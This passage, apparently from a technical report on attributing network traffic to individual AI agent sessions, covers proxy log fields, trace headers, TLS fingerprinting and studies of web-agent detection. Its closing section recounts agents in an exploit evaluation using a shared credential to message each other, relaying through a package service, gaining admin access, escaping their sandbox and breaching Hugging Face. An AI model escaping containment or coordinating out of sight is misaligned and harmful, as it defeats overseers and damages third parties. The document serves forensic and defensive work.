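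An operator can avoid the problem by giving each session its own connection pool. Envoy creates separate pools for requests that differ in internal data the operator has marked as shared with the outgoing connection, and this data could include a verified session identifier. Each outgoing connection would then belong to one session, but the proxy would need many more connections, up to 1,600 to the registry with 400 sessions and four threads.

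### Log fields in Envoy and Squid

Step 3 works only if the proxy logs its own outgoing port. The detailed field reference in Envoy's *Access logging* and the equivalent page for Squid, a long-established caching proxy, list these fields:

| Purpose | Envoy | Squid |
|---|---|---|
| Client's address and port | `DOWNSTREAM_DIRECT_REMOTE_ADDRESS` | `>a` and `>p` |
| Incoming connection | `CONNECTION_ID` | `transport::>connection_id` |
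| Proxy's outgoing address and port | `UPSTREAM_LOCAL_ADDRESS` | `<la` and `<lp` |
| Destination's address and port | `UPSTREAM_REMOTE_ADDRESS` | `<a` and `<p` |
| Outgoing connection | `UPSTREAM_CONNECTION_ID` | None |
| Request | `STREAM_ID` | `master_xaction` |
| Number of attempts | `UPSTREAM_REQUEST_ATTEMPT_COUNT` | `request_attempts` |

Neither program logs the outgoing port by default. An operator who never changed the log format would have to match the NAT's record to a request by destination and time, and would face the 40 candidates calculated earlier even though the complaint included a port. In Squid, a suitable format might be:

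```
logformat join %tS %tr %>a %>p %<la %<lp %<a %<p %ue %rm %ru %Ss %request_attempts
```

Squid has no identifier for the outgoing connection, so the operator has to group requests by outgoing address and port, destination and time. Envoy has one, but its connection identifiers can repeat after a restart or on another instance. The numbers Squid does assign also overlap between workers. The log should therefore include the proxy's host name and, for Squid, a way to tell workers apart.

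Envoy also has a field called `DOWNSTREAM_REMOTE_ADDRESS`, without `DIRECT`, which is unreliable for attribution. Its value can come from the `X-Forwarded-For` header, which proxies use to pass on a client's address. Envoy's *HTTP header manipulation* explains that the default settings trust the last address in that header if a request has one. Code in one sandbox could therefore add a header with another sandbox's address, and Envoy would log the request under that address. The `DIRECT` field always contains the address the connection came from.

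Squid's `un` field, which contains the user name, can't identify the session in a design like V7's, where the user name is `x` for every session and the token is in the password. Squid's `credentials` field contains the password under Basic authentication, so using it would write working tokens to the log. A better choice is to have a helper program verify the token and return the session identifier as a user name, which Squid can log as `ue`. In Envoy, a filter that checks the token can store the identifier as metadata for the log. If clients use workload certificates, `DOWNSTREAM_PEER_URI_SAN` contains the SPIFFE name.

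### Records that don't line up

A search can fail because a connection is still open. According to Envoy's *Access logging* overview, Envoy by default writes a log entry only when a connection or request ends. If a sandbox opens a tunnel at 12:05 and keeps it open for three hours, an investigator searching at 13:00 will find the NAT mapping but no proxy log entry for the tunnel. Envoy can also write entries at the start and at regular intervals. The entry it writes when a request arrives doesn't yet include the destination, so the entry it writes after connecting to the destination is a more useful start record.

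simedw reports that a NAT entry can time out while the proxy still treats the connection as open, and that Linux detects the dead connection only if a checking feature called keepalive is on, after about two hours by default. During that time, the NAT could give the outside port to someone else while the proxy's log still showed the old connection, so the operator should rely on the NAT's record to determine who had the port. V7 changed its proxy to send a first probe after five idle seconds and up to three probes at three-second intervals, so it detects a dead connection in about 14 seconds.

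Flow logs often split one connection into several records. A flow collector typically writes a record at fixed intervals while a connection is active, and again after a period of inactivity. With one-minute intervals, a three-hour connection produces about 180 records. To total the connection's bytes, the operator adds up the records that have the same five-tuple and fall within a single NAT mapping. A later connection can have the same five-tuple, so adding up records without checking the mapping could combine two sessions.

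Retries cause the opposite problem, in which one request produces several connections. Suppose the proxy's first attempt, from port 52310, fails and its second, from port 52377, succeeds. Squid logs only the last connection, so a search of its log for port 52310 finds nothing. Envoy's ordinary log has one entry for the client's request, with the number of attempts. Envoy's *Router (proto)* describes an additional log with an entry for each outgoing request, including every retry. An operator needs this log to match each attempt to its NAT mapping.

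Envoy may also open connections that it never uses. If a connection to one of a server's addresses takes longer than 300 milliseconds, Envoy starts another to the next address on its list and uses whichever succeeds. The unused connection can leave a NAT mapping that carried a few packets but no request.

Some requests have no outside flow because the proxy answers them from its cache. If one session downloads a library and the proxy keeps a copy, 50 other sessions could receive the same file without any traffic to the registry. The outside flow belongs to the first session, so finding every session that received a malicious library also requires the proxy's log entries for cached responses. Envoy marks these responses with the flag `RFCF`. Squid logs zero attempts for them, unless it contacted the server to check that its copy was still current.

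V7's proxy also answers some requests without contacting the destination. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends a few requests at startup to check its configuration, and the proxy immediately returns a 404 error. The proxy can also send a request meant for Anthropic's API to Google's Gemini model. The host name the agent requested then doesn't match the destination in the NAT log, so an operator who joins the records by host name will miss the connection, though joining them by outgoing port still works.

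### Linking a tool call to a request

Investigators often need to know which command caused a connection, not just which session. The agent's *transcript* lists its *tool calls*, the commands and other actions the model requested, but it doesn't contain ports. The operator therefore needs a value that appears in both the transcript and the proxy's log.

The W3C, which sets standards for the web, defines one in its Trace Context standard. A program adds a `traceparent` header to each request, for example:

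```
traceparent: 00-5c1f0e7a93b24d6688e2a4f7c90b13de-2b7e9a40c51d8f36-01
```

The header's four parts are the version, a trace identifier for the whole operation, an identifier for the step that sent the request, and flags. The software that runs the agent's commands could create a trace for each task and a step identifier for each tool call, write both in the transcript, and pass them to the command. The proxy would log the header, and the operator could search the transcript for the same values. Envoy can log the trace identifier as `TRACE_ID`, but the operator must also log the step identifier from the header to find the tool call.

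Many programs don't send the header; package installers, for example, normally don't support it. Over HTTPS, only a decrypting proxy can read it. When the header is missing or unreadable, the operator can match connections to tool calls by time. If one tool call ran from 12:14:06.9 to 12:14:09.1 and no other was running, that call probably caused a connection opened at 12:14:07.4, although a background process from an earlier call could also have opened it.

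A trace identifier sent from the sandbox cannot be trusted on its own, because it is unsigned and any code there can read it, change it or copy one from elsewhere. A malicious install script could label its requests with the identifier of a harmless tool call. The software that creates the identifiers should therefore record which session received each one, so that the operator can compare that session with the one in the verified token. If trace 5c1f… was issued to s-4127 but arrives with s-4133's token, the operator should attribute the request to s-4133 and look for the cause of the mismatch. A match confirms the session but not the tool call, since code in s-4127 could still use the identifier of a different tool call from the same session.

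Request identifiers need the same caution, because code in a sandbox may be able to set them. Envoy's `STREAM_ID` has the same value as the `X-Request-ID` header, and Envoy keeps the client's value if it classifies the request as internal. In one common configuration, a request is internal if it comes from a private address and has no `X-Forwarded-For` header. A sandbox at 10.20.0.57 meets both conditions, so its code could send any identifier it chose, or the same one for many requests. Envoy's manual warns that another header, in which callers name their own service, "could be easily spoofed by any internal entity". The proxy should generate its own identifier for each request and keep the sandbox's value in a separate field.

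### Reporting the result

A join should return a grade and the evidence for it, not just a session's name. The possible grades are unique match, several candidates and no match.

For a *unique match*, exactly one session fits at the end of the join, and the logs have no known gaps in the time window. The report should list the keys and the number of matches that chance alone would produce, for example:

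```
grade=unique session=s-4127
start_window=12:14:06/12:14:08
keys=outside_port,destination,proxy_port,token_session
expected_chance_matches=0.0006 known_log_gaps=none
```

A match must be unique for the thing being identified, whether that is a connection or a session. In the pooling example, the outside port matches one connection, but three sessions share that connection, so the port alone doesn't identify the session.

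If there are several candidates, the report should list all of them. The operator shouldn't pick the one with the closest timestamp, because with 41 candidates in two seconds, a small clock error can change which one is closest. Byte counts or the path of the requested file may rule out some candidates, and the report should state which evidence ruled them out.

*No match* means the join can't trace an outside flow to a session, and the point where it stopped helps explain why. If there is no NAT mapping, the complaint may contain the wrong port or time, the NAT may have lost the record, or another device may be using the address. If there is a mapping but its inside address isn't the proxy's, the traffic bypassed the proxy, which is a security problem even if the assignment record identifies the sandbox.

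If the mapping leads to the proxy but the proxy's log has no matching entry, the operator should first check for connections that are still open, failed attempts and lost log entries. The proxy also makes some connections of its own, for example to update its software. If none of these accounts for the flow, someone may have altered the proxy's log or may be running their own code on the proxy.

Operators can run the join on all outside flows every day, without waiting for a complaint, and count those with no match. If the invented fleet's logs lost one record in 10,000, about 1,700 connections a day would have no match, spread across destinations roughly in proportion to normal traffic. If 300 of them went to one server that no session had requested through the proxy, lost records would be an unlikely explanation, and the operator should investigate that server first.

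## Client fingerprints and traffic patterns

If a log is missing or a complaint lacks the source port, an analyst can still look for clues in how a client sets up its encryption, when it opens connections and how much data it transfers. Encryption doesn't hide these features, and they exist whether or not the client presents a credential. But they depend mostly on the client's software, and all 400 sandboxes in the invented fleet may well run the same software.

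### What the ClientHello contains

A TLS connection starts with a *handshake*, in which the client and the server agree on encryption keys. The client's first message, the *ClientHello*, is unencrypted because the two sides don't have keys yet. It contains:

- the TLS versions that the client supports
- its cipher suites (the combinations of encryption methods it accepts), in order of preference
- its extensions, which are optional features such as the name of the server it wants to reach
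- the elliptic curves and signature algorithms it can use

The message also contains random values that change with every connection. A client fingerprint ignores those and summarises the lists, which usually come from the program's TLS library. APNIC's *JA4+ network fingerprinting* (2023) explains that a program written in Go will probably have the same fingerprint as other Go programs, and that the same is true of Python and Java. It gives the same fingerprint for two Go programs: Sliver, which attackers use to control computers, and Addigy, which companies use to manage Apple devices.

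### Computing a JA3

Engineers at the software company Salesforce published JA3 in 2017. It takes five fields from the ClientHello, writes them as decimal numbers in the order the client sent them, and separates the fields with commas. JA3's documentation includes this example, which comes from an old client:

```
769,47-53-5-10-49161-49162-49171-49172-50-56-19-4,0-10-11,23-24-25,0
```

| Field | Value | Meaning |
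|---|---|---|
| TLS version | 769 | TLS 1.0 |
| Cipher suites | 47-53-…-4 | Twelve suites, starting with the client's first choice |
| Extensions | 0-10-11 | Server name, supported curves, point formats |
| Curves | 23-24-25 | Three standard curves |
| Point formats | 0 | Uncompressed points |

The last step is to apply MD5, a function that turns any text into 32 hexadecimal characters. The result is the client's JA3:

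```
ada70206e40642a3e4461f35503241d5
```

An analyst cannot recover the lists from a JA3 hash, so identifying a client requires a table of known values. For example, *When Agents Look Like Beacons* (Sohail, 2026) reports the hash `cf712d3b01ab6bfd22ca983b4748ab2f` for httpx, a Python library that makes web requests. Without such an entry, an analyst could not tell from the hash that the client was a Python program.

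### Chrome's shuffled extensions and JA4

JA3 depends on the order of the extensions. Since early 2023, Chrome has shuffled its extensions for each connection so that servers don't come to rely on a particular order. If the client in the example above shuffled its extensions, its third field might change from `0-10-11` to `11-0-10`, which would completely change the MD5 hash. Chrome sends about 16 extensions, which have about 21 trillion possible orders. Even if a few extensions keep fixed positions, one copy of Chrome will almost never produce the same JA3 twice. An analyst who treated each JA3 as a separate client would count hundreds of clients in a single sandbox.

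JA4, which dates from 2023, sorts the extensions before hashing them, so the shuffling has no effect. A JA4 has three parts separated by underscores. APNIC lists this one for Chrome:

```
t13d1516h2_8daaf6152771_e5627efa2ab1
```

The first part is readable without a table of known values:

| Characters | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `t` | The connection uses TCP (`q` would mean QUIC, which runs over UDP) |
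| `13` | TLS 1.3 |
| `d` | The ClientHello includes the server's domain name |
| `15` | 15 cipher suites |
| `16` | 16 extensions |
| `h2` | The client's first choice of protocol is HTTP/2 |

For the second part, the software writes the 15 cipher suites as hexadecimal codes and sorts them:

```
002f,0035,009c,009d,1301,1302,1303,c013,c014,c02b,c02c,c02f,c030,cca8,cca9
```

It then applies another hash function, SHA-256, and keeps the first 12 characters, `8daaf6152771`.

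The third part covers the extensions. The software sorts their codes, leaving out the server name and the protocol choice because the first part already covers them. That leaves 14 of the 16. After an underscore, it adds the signature algorithms in the client's own order:

```
0005,000a,000b,000d,0012,0015,0017,001b,0023,002b,002d,0033,4469,ff01
_0403,0804,0401,0503,0805,0501,0806,0601
```

The text is a single line, split here to fit, and the first 12 characters of its SHA-256 hash are `e5627efa2ab1`. JA3 and JA4 skip the dummy values that Chrome adds to its lists to check that servers ignore values they don't recognise.

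An analyst can also compare the three parts of a JA4 fingerprint separately. APNIC describes a scanner that keeps changing its single cipher suite, which produces a huge number of different JA3 fingerprints. Only the second part of its JA4 changes, so GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, can track the scanner by the other two.

One program can still have several JA4s. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, recorded these two from the cloud version of BrowserUse, an AI agent that operates a web browser:

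```
t13d1516h2_8daaf6152771_02713d6af862   new connection
t13d1517h2_8daaf6152771_b0da82dd1658   reconnection
```

When a client reconnects to a server it has used recently, it can add an extension that refers to keys from the earlier connection. The extension count in the fingerprint then rises from 16 to 17 and the last part of the fingerprint changes, although the program is the same. Some logs have no fingerprint for these connections. According to Cloudflare's *JA3/JA4 fingerprint*, the company does not calculate one when a client resumes a TLS session this way, and plain HTTP has no TLS handshake to fingerprint.

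### How far a fingerprint narrows the search

Information theory provides a way to measure how much a fingerprint helps. Singling out one of 400 equally likely sessions takes log₂(400), or about 8.6 *bits*, where each bit halves the number of candidates. Suppose the fleet's sandboxes use three client programs, which open 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the connections. The average information in one fingerprint is its *entropy*, the sum of each share multiplied by the bits that the share is worth:

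```
0.5 × log2(1/0.5) + 0.3 × log2(1/0.3) + 0.2 × log2(1/0.2)
  = 0.50 + 0.52 + 0.46
  = about 1.5 bits
```

If each session used only one of the programs, the fingerprint would reduce the 400 candidates to 200, 120 or 80, and the investigator would still need about seven more bits to identify the session. More likely, every session uses all three, because the sandboxes are copies of the same image. The fingerprint then identifies the program but gives no information about which session ran it.

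A fingerprint could still help narrow down the candidate connections. In the earlier example of a complaint without a port, 40 other connections matched by chance. If the registry had logged the fingerprint of the program with a 20 per cent share, and the same shares applied to registry traffic, only about eight of those 40 would remain.

Collecting more fingerprints from the same program adds nothing, because its connections all have the same JA4, apart from reconnections. Adding related features helps less than it seems to, because a browser's User-Agent header (its declared name and version), HTTP/2 settings and JA4 all come from the same program and usually change together.

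The 1.5 bits are an average, and a rare fingerprint can provide much more. If one agent compiles a program with an unusual TLS library that no other session uses, the program's fingerprint provides the full 8.6 bits. The operator can only know that a fingerprint is unique by logging the fingerprints of every session, since one that looks unusual to an outsider may be common inside the fleet.

### Where the original handshake is visible

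NAT changes a connection's address and port but not the ClientHello. A CONNECT tunnel also leaves the ClientHello intact, because the client does the TLS handshake with the destination and the proxy only forwards the bytes. The destination therefore receives the client's own ClientHello from the platform's address. The proxy can read the ClientHello too, since it is unencrypted.

With TLS interception, the client performs its handshake with the proxy, which performs a second one with the destination. The destination receives the proxy's ClientHello, so all 400 sandboxes appear to run the same client. The proxy can log the client's original ClientHello, but the destination never receives it.

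| Arrangement | ClientHello that the destination receives | Who can log the client's own |
|---|---|---|
| NAT only | The client's | The platform and the destination |
| CONNECT tunnel | The client's | The proxy and the destination |
| TLS interception | The proxy's | The proxy |
| Plain HTTP | None | Nobody |

Fayolle and colleagues encountered this effect by accident when they put one of their test websites behind Cloudflare's protection and visited it with two download programs, cURL and wget. These programs normally have very different fingerprints, since the version of wget they used offers 75 cipher suites and cURL offers 30. On the protected site, both appeared with the same JA4 fingerprint, which belonged to Cloudflare.

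That proxy was on the destination's side, which is common and can also affect complaints. If a package registry uses such a proxy service, the fingerprint in the registry's log may be the proxy's, while the proxy service has the client's. An investigator who wants the client's fingerprint should find out where a fingerprint was recorded before comparing it with others.

A platform that intercepts TLS can preserve client fingerprints by calculating the JA4 fingerprint of each incoming connection and logging it with the session identifier. It should log the fingerprint of its outgoing connection separately. If its proxy pools connections, one outgoing handshake can cover requests from many sessions.

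### Imitating another client

A ClientHello doesn't prove which software sent it, because the client chooses the lists it contains. Some software libraries copy the lists that popular browsers send, but a program can look like Chrome more simply by running Chrome. Jarad and Bıçakcı (2026), in *When Handshakes Tell the Truth*, acknowledge that their bot detector can't distinguish a person from a script that operates a real browser, because the fingerprints are identical. They also expect it to fail against tools that copy a browser's ClientHello exactly.

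A matching fingerprint is weak evidence because a handshake that looks like Chrome's may come from Chrome, a program that uses Chrome or a program that imitates Chrome well. A mismatch is stronger evidence because an imitator has to keep the handshake, the HTTP headers and the values that scripts on a web page can read consistent with one another.

Agents that try to hide often fail. Fayolle and colleagues tested Crawl4AI, a tool that collects web pages for language models, on Linux with version 145 of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based. In stealth mode, it often identified itself as Chrome 95 on Windows. Crawl4AI changed the version in the header but not the version the browser reports to scripts, so a website can detect the false one by running a script. In several cases, turning on an agent's stealth mode made anti-bot systems more likely to block it.

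### Telling web agents apart

Two studies from 2026 measured how well a website can recognise *web agents*, AI agents that operate a browser. In *Whose Agent Are You*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues built a site with seven test pages and ran six agents through it 30 times each: AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern and those of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. For comparison, they recruited 30 people and ran three conventional crawlers, programs that follow links and download pages. Fayolle and colleagues sent 12 tools, half of them web agents, to ten sites and also visited the sites themselves. They kept data from 1,383 visits.

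Both groups trained programs to work out which tool had made a visit, using different kinds of evidence. The table gives the share of correct answers:

| Evidence | Kang and colleagues | Fayolle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| TLS handshake | 0.767 | 0.454 |
| IP address and its network | | 0.596 |
| IP address and TLS handshake | | 0.806 |
| HTTP headers | 0.820 | |
| Timing of requests | 0.857 | |
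| Browser properties | | 0.931 |
| Mouse and keyboard activity | 1.000 | |
| Everything combined | 1.000 | 0.993 |

(Kang and colleagues' TLS figure also includes HTTP/2 settings, and their last two figures leave out the crawlers, which don't run the page's scripts. Fayolle and colleagues left out the simplest download tools.)

The classes in both studies were products and software frameworks, and the second study also included different modes of one product. Neither study tried to distinguish two runs of the same agent. A program trained this way learns to ignore differences between runs, because it has to give all 30 runs of Claude the same label. If it worked perfectly on the invented fleet, it would put all 400 sessions in one class.

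Kang and colleagues faced a small version of the shared-address problem. Their three crawlers used the same public address, so the researchers ran the crawls one at a time, with a gap after each, and matched requests to crawls by time. A platform with 400 simultaneous sessions can't use this method because the sessions overlap.

Even different products can be hard to tell apart by their handshakes. In Kang and colleagues' tests, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had almost identical handshakes and headers, and the classifier identified no Gemini runs correctly from either signal. It needed the timing of requests or the mouse and keyboard activity to distinguish the three.

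The clearest difference between handshakes in that study was that Browser Use and Skyvern preferred one kind of encryption and the other four agents preferred another. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the machines rather than the agents, because Chromium changes its order of preference depending on whether the processor has special hardware for AES, a common encryption method. In a fleet with both types of host, the order could indicate which type a connection came from. JA4 would not reveal it because it sorts the cipher suites, and the shuffled extensions make JA3 useless here too, so the operator would have to log the cipher suites in their original order.

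Fayolle and colleagues found only 21 different JA4s in all their visits. Even if these were equally common, a JA4 would provide only log₂(21), or 4.4 bits, about half of what it takes to identify one session among 400. Agents that ran on the researchers' own computers often had the same JA4s as the researchers, because both used ordinary Chrome. ChatGPT's agent, which runs in OpenAI's cloud, was much easier to recognise because all 65 of its visits had the same JA4, which no other tool shared.

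The higher figures in the table would be difficult to achieve on an agent platform. All sandboxes behind one public address have the same IP evidence, which leaves the 0.454 that Fayolle and colleagues reported for the handshake alone. Browser properties such as screen size and number of processor cores are available only if the client runs the scripts on a page. A package installer doesn't run scripts from a page, so a registry could not collect these properties.

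The near-perfect results may also not last. Kang and colleagues tested on the same agent versions they trained on, and they warn that accuracy could fall as the agents change. When they removed the features most likely to reflect the machine or the network, their average F1 score for TLS, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.744 to 0.711.

Jarad and Bıçakcı tackled a much easier problem, separating "bad bots" from other clients. They trained a classifier on 227,404 records from JA4DB, a public fingerprint database. It was right 98.6 per cent of the time, with an F1 score of 0.973. Always answering "not a bad bot" would have been right about 74 per cent of the time. Because the classifier has only two classes, it cannot identify a product, let alone a session.

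Even the 98.6 per cent may be too high. Jarad and Bıçakcı removed well-known crawlers such as Google's, then labelled a record as a bad bot if its application field contained the word "bot". They also list that field among the program's inputs. If the program used the field, it may have learned to classify records by the word "bot" instead of by the fingerprint.

### Recognising a user from flow records

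Flow records contain no handshake, but their times, packet counts and byte counts can be enough to detect a particular person behind a NAT, as Verde, Ateniese and colleagues showed in *No NAT'd User left Behind* (2014). They worked with a public Wi-Fi network in which about 1,100 people at a time shared two public addresses. To learn the traffic patterns of five volunteers' phones, they first had the volunteers spend eight hours on an access point that the researchers controlled.

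The method worked as follows:

1. Group each volunteer's flows by the service contacted, defined by a range of addresses and a port.
2. For each service, train a statistical model on the gaps between records, the numbers of packets and bytes, and the direction of the traffic.
3. Apply the models to the records of the whole network, and count how many flows in each hour resemble the volunteer's.
4. Use those counts to decide whether the volunteer was online in that hour.

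The test covered 24 hours and about 100 million records. The method was wrong for six of the 120 volunteer-hours. Precision (the share of detections that were correct) and recall (the share of online hours detected) were both at least 0.9 for every volunteer.

The hourly result doesn't assign individual flows to people. In an earlier test with 26 users, the models for single connections were much less accurate, with an average F1 score of 0.49 for encrypted web traffic. Combining many weak matches over an hour reliably showed whether a user was present, but an investigator with only one suspicious connection can't use this method.

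The method also relied on users' habits. The volunteers had contacted only 0.02 per cent of the address ranges that appeared in the test, and traffic to a service that few people use is strong evidence of who sent it. Automatic traffic, such as a phone's requests for satellite-positioning data, was hard to attribute because it looked much the same for everyone.

Agent sessions provide less data for profiling. An hour-long session would end before eight hours of profiling could finish, and the next one might have a different user and task. Most of the traffic is automatic, and much of it goes to the same registries and model providers. The approach might suit an agent that works for one user for weeks and regularly contacts unusual services, but the list of services could then be enough to identify it without a model of packet timings.

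### Inferring the task

Investigators who can't identify a session from its traffic may still be able to tell what it was doing. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 3,114 agent runs, covering 20 tasks in five broad scenarios: programming and data work, answering general questions, assessing scientific evidence, operating applications, and cyberattacks. They recorded each run's encrypted traffic with a log of the agent's actions, and evaluated 13 existing traffic analysis methods, which could use packet sizes, directions and times, but not addresses or content.

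In the first test, which was to name the scenario, the methods were right between 43.1 and 72.7 per cent of the time. Always guessing the largest scenario, general questions, would have been right about 33 per cent of the time. The methods most often confused general questions with scientific evidence, because both involve searching, reading and writing an answer.

In the second test, eight methods had to assign each action, such as searching the web or creating a piece of code, to one of 47 groups. They scored between 35.5 and 46.2 per cent. A quarter of the actions were searches, so always answering "search" would have scored 25 per cent. Most of the correct answers were for actions in the ten most common groups.

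In the third test, detecting malicious runs, all 13 methods scored above 90 per cent accuracy. That figure is misleading because only 20 of the 209 test runs were malicious, so a program that never raised an alarm would have scored 90.4 per cent. Seven methods caught fewer than half of the malicious runs. The methods were best at detecting attacks on websites, which involve distinctive scans and probes. Four methods detected none of the runs that wrote malicious code, because the traffic looked like ordinary programming. With only 20 malicious runs, each one changes the detection rate by five percentage points.

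Calls to the language model were the most useful traffic. Eight methods scored on average 5.6 percentage points higher on the scenario test when they received only those calls, and 4.3 points lower when the calls were missing. If a platform runs the model loop outside the sandbox, as Anthropic's hosted agents do, the sandbox's flow records would not include these calls.

The labels in ANT describe tasks and actions, not individual sessions. Each run also had its own network namespace, so the methods were tested on traffic that was already separated by run. An observer outside the platform's NAT sees the traffic of all sessions mixed together and would first have to separate it, which is the original attribution problem. An operator who can separate it by sandbox already has better evidence of the session than any of these methods provides, but might use them to check whether a session's traffic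 is consistent with the task in its transcript.

### Regular connections and malware

Security teams already use timing to find malware, which often contacts its controller at regular intervals to ask for instructions, a pattern called *beaconing*. Agents also contact servers repeatedly at machine speed, particularly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to call remote tools. Sohail tested whether common monitoring software would confuse agent traffic with beaconing.

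Sohail used synthetic traffic rather than recordings of real agents. His program generated 11 profiles: seven of agents using MCP, two of malware, one of a person browsing and one of ordinary automation. He ran each profile five times for 60 seconds under three conditions, in which the monitoring software received encrypted, decrypted or plain traffic. Suricata, which compares traffic with known attack patterns, had more than 44,000 rules and produced no alerts for malware or data theft. RITA, which scores how regular the connections between two machines are on a scale from 0 to 1, gave every profile 0.0.

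Sohail concludes that RITA misses MCP traffic because an agent's irregular thinking time makes its connections look unlike malware's. His results don't establish this, because the malware profiles also scored 0.0. He explains that each malware run produced fewer than 12 connection records, and that RITA reports 0.0 when it has too few to calculate a score. One malware profile sent about ten requests a second, so most of its requests must have shared connections. The MCP profiles may also have produced too few records. Testing this would require longer runs and a malware profile that RITA detects.

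Shared addresses can also hide regular timing from this kind of analysis. If one sandbox in the hypothetical fleet contacted the registry exactly every 20 seconds, the pattern would be obvious in a log of sandbox addresses. Outside the NAT, RITA would treat all 400 sandboxes as one machine that opens 20 connections a second, and the regular pattern would be lost among the other connections. An operator should therefore run this analysis on records from the host or the incoming side of the proxy.

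### Narrowing candidates and checking declared clients

Fingerprints and timing are most useful when other evidence has produced a short list of connections, such as those to the registry that fit the time in a complaint. If the complaint includes a JA4 fingerprint, the operator can compare it with the one the proxy logged for each of those connections. The operator's report should state that a JA4 match identifies a type of client, not a session.

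The order matters because an investigator who starts from a fingerprint can be misled when many sessions share it. If every sandbox runs the same Python installer, finding that installer's JA4 fingerprint in a suspect session is not evidence against that session.

The other use is to find sessions whose traffic doesn't fit the client they declare. A decrypting proxy might log this:

```
session=s-4127 user_agent="Chrome/144.0.0.0"
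ja4=t13d190900_9dc949149365_97f8aa674fd9
```

The header names Chrome, but the JA4 matches the one APNIC lists for Sliver and Addigy, the two Go programs. Chrome's JA4 would have `h2` at the end of its first part, where this one has `00` because the client didn't specify an application protocol. The operator can be fairly confident that the request did not come from an ordinary copy of Chrome. A kernel sensor's record, if there is one, would identify the program that opened the connection.

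A mismatched fingerprint may be innocent. In Kang and colleagues' tests, 14 per cent of Skyvern's connections and 7.2 per cent of AutoGen's differed from the usual Chrome handshake, possibly because other programs made some of the requests. Even if only 1 per cent of the fleet's connections were mismatched, the operator would get about 173,000 alerts a day. It would be more practical to record which fingerprints each type of sandbox normally produces and investigate only new ones.

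APNIC recommends this kind of monitoring for networks where the software rarely changes. On a network that runs only Linux, for example, a Windows fingerprint would be unexpected. APNIC also warns against approving a fixed list of fingerprints, because software updates change them. Agent sandboxes are harder to monitor this way because agents install and write programs as part of their job. A new fingerprint in a coding session may mean only that the agent installed a library, which the operator can check in the transcript.

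A sudden change in fingerprint can also help detect a copied token. If a session has used only Python clients for half an hour and its token then arrives with a Go fingerprint, the operator should check which sandbox sent it. A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the token is safe, because a thief could be using the same Python library.

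## How shared credentials and relays break attribution

Most of the records described so far identify a session because its sandbox opened the connection itself, using its own address or credential. Many platforms also give sandboxes shared internal services, such as a package mirror, which stores copies of software libraries so that sandboxes don't have to contact public registries. If every sandbox logs in to the mirror with the same credential, the mirror's log identifies only the group, as with a shared API key. If the mirror fetches something from the internet for a sandbox, it acts as a *relay*, and every log beyond the mirror contains the mirror's address instead of the sandbox's.

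Suppose all 400 sandboxes in the invented fleet use a mirror at 10.40.0.8 and log in as `package-reader`. When one sandbox asks for a file that the mirror doesn't have, the mirror fetches it from an outside server. The mirror's log contains a request from `package-reader`, and the NAT log contains a connection from 10.40.0.8. Both entries are accurate, but an operator can't use them to identify which session asked for the file.

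An egress proxy is also a relay, but operators set it up to record who requested each connection. They may not think of a package mirror as a route to the internet.

### The shared package service at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Each run had its own container and was not supposed to reach the internet. The runs installed software through Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which OpenAI hosted on its own network.

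OpenAI had designed these network controls partly to avoid gaps in attributing models' network actions, but many research workloads shared one Artifactory credential by design. In May, agents started using that credential to leave each other messages on Artifactory, which didn't require exploiting a vulnerability. On 26 May, agents also began using Artifactory as a relay by getting it to request pages from outside servers for them (*server-side request forgery*).

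In late June, agents exploited a flaw to gain administrator access with the shared credential. OpenAI rebuilt the service and removed the shared credential from new research workloads on 5 and 6 July. This closed one route to administrator access but didn't give each run its own identity. The rebuilt service still accepted some anonymous requests. Logs can't record an account name for those, so the operator has only the source address to work with, which is no better for attribution than a shared name.

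On 8 July, agents exploited other vulnerabilities to reach the internet through the rebuilt service. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

### Linking the two companies' investigations

OpenAI had an early warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many ports to find out which services are running. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation that was using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

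The responders traced the sweep to an evaluation, so they knew which experiment to examine, but an evaluation can include many agents. The ExploitGym experiments of early July included tens of thousands. OpenAI doesn't report whether the responders also identified the individual runs behind the sweep.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) followed on 16 July and attributed the break-in to an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory's access rights, and responders traced this to ExploitGym too. They still had no evidence of a connection with Hugging Face.

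The connection emerged on 20 July from three clues:

| Clue | Where it appeared | What it linked |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face credentials | Among files OpenAI preserved from an account at a third service | The agents and the theft that Hugging Face was investigating |
| OpenAI's Artifactory hostname | In Hugging Face's investigation | The break-in and OpenAI's network |
| The account at the third service | In both investigations | The two companies' cases |

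The credentials were useful because Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in. The third service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, stores software packages and container images. Agents had used a leaked credential to take over one customer's account there and keep files in it.

These clues linked the organisations but did not identify individual sessions. Any run that used Artifactory as a relay could have left the same hostname in Hugging Face's records, and many agents could use the stolen credentials and the account at Organization 1. The clues gave OpenAI good reason to search its own records, but it still had to find the individual runs. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI staff told a security conference in August that the company had used 3 million GPU hours on its investigation.

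As the destination of the traffic, Hugging Face could determine little about the number of agents. Its reconstruction, quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, attributes about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July to "an autonomous AI agent" driven by several OpenAI models. Investigators with access to OpenAI's records counted hundreds of agents.

### Counting the agents

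Those investigators came from METR, which evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

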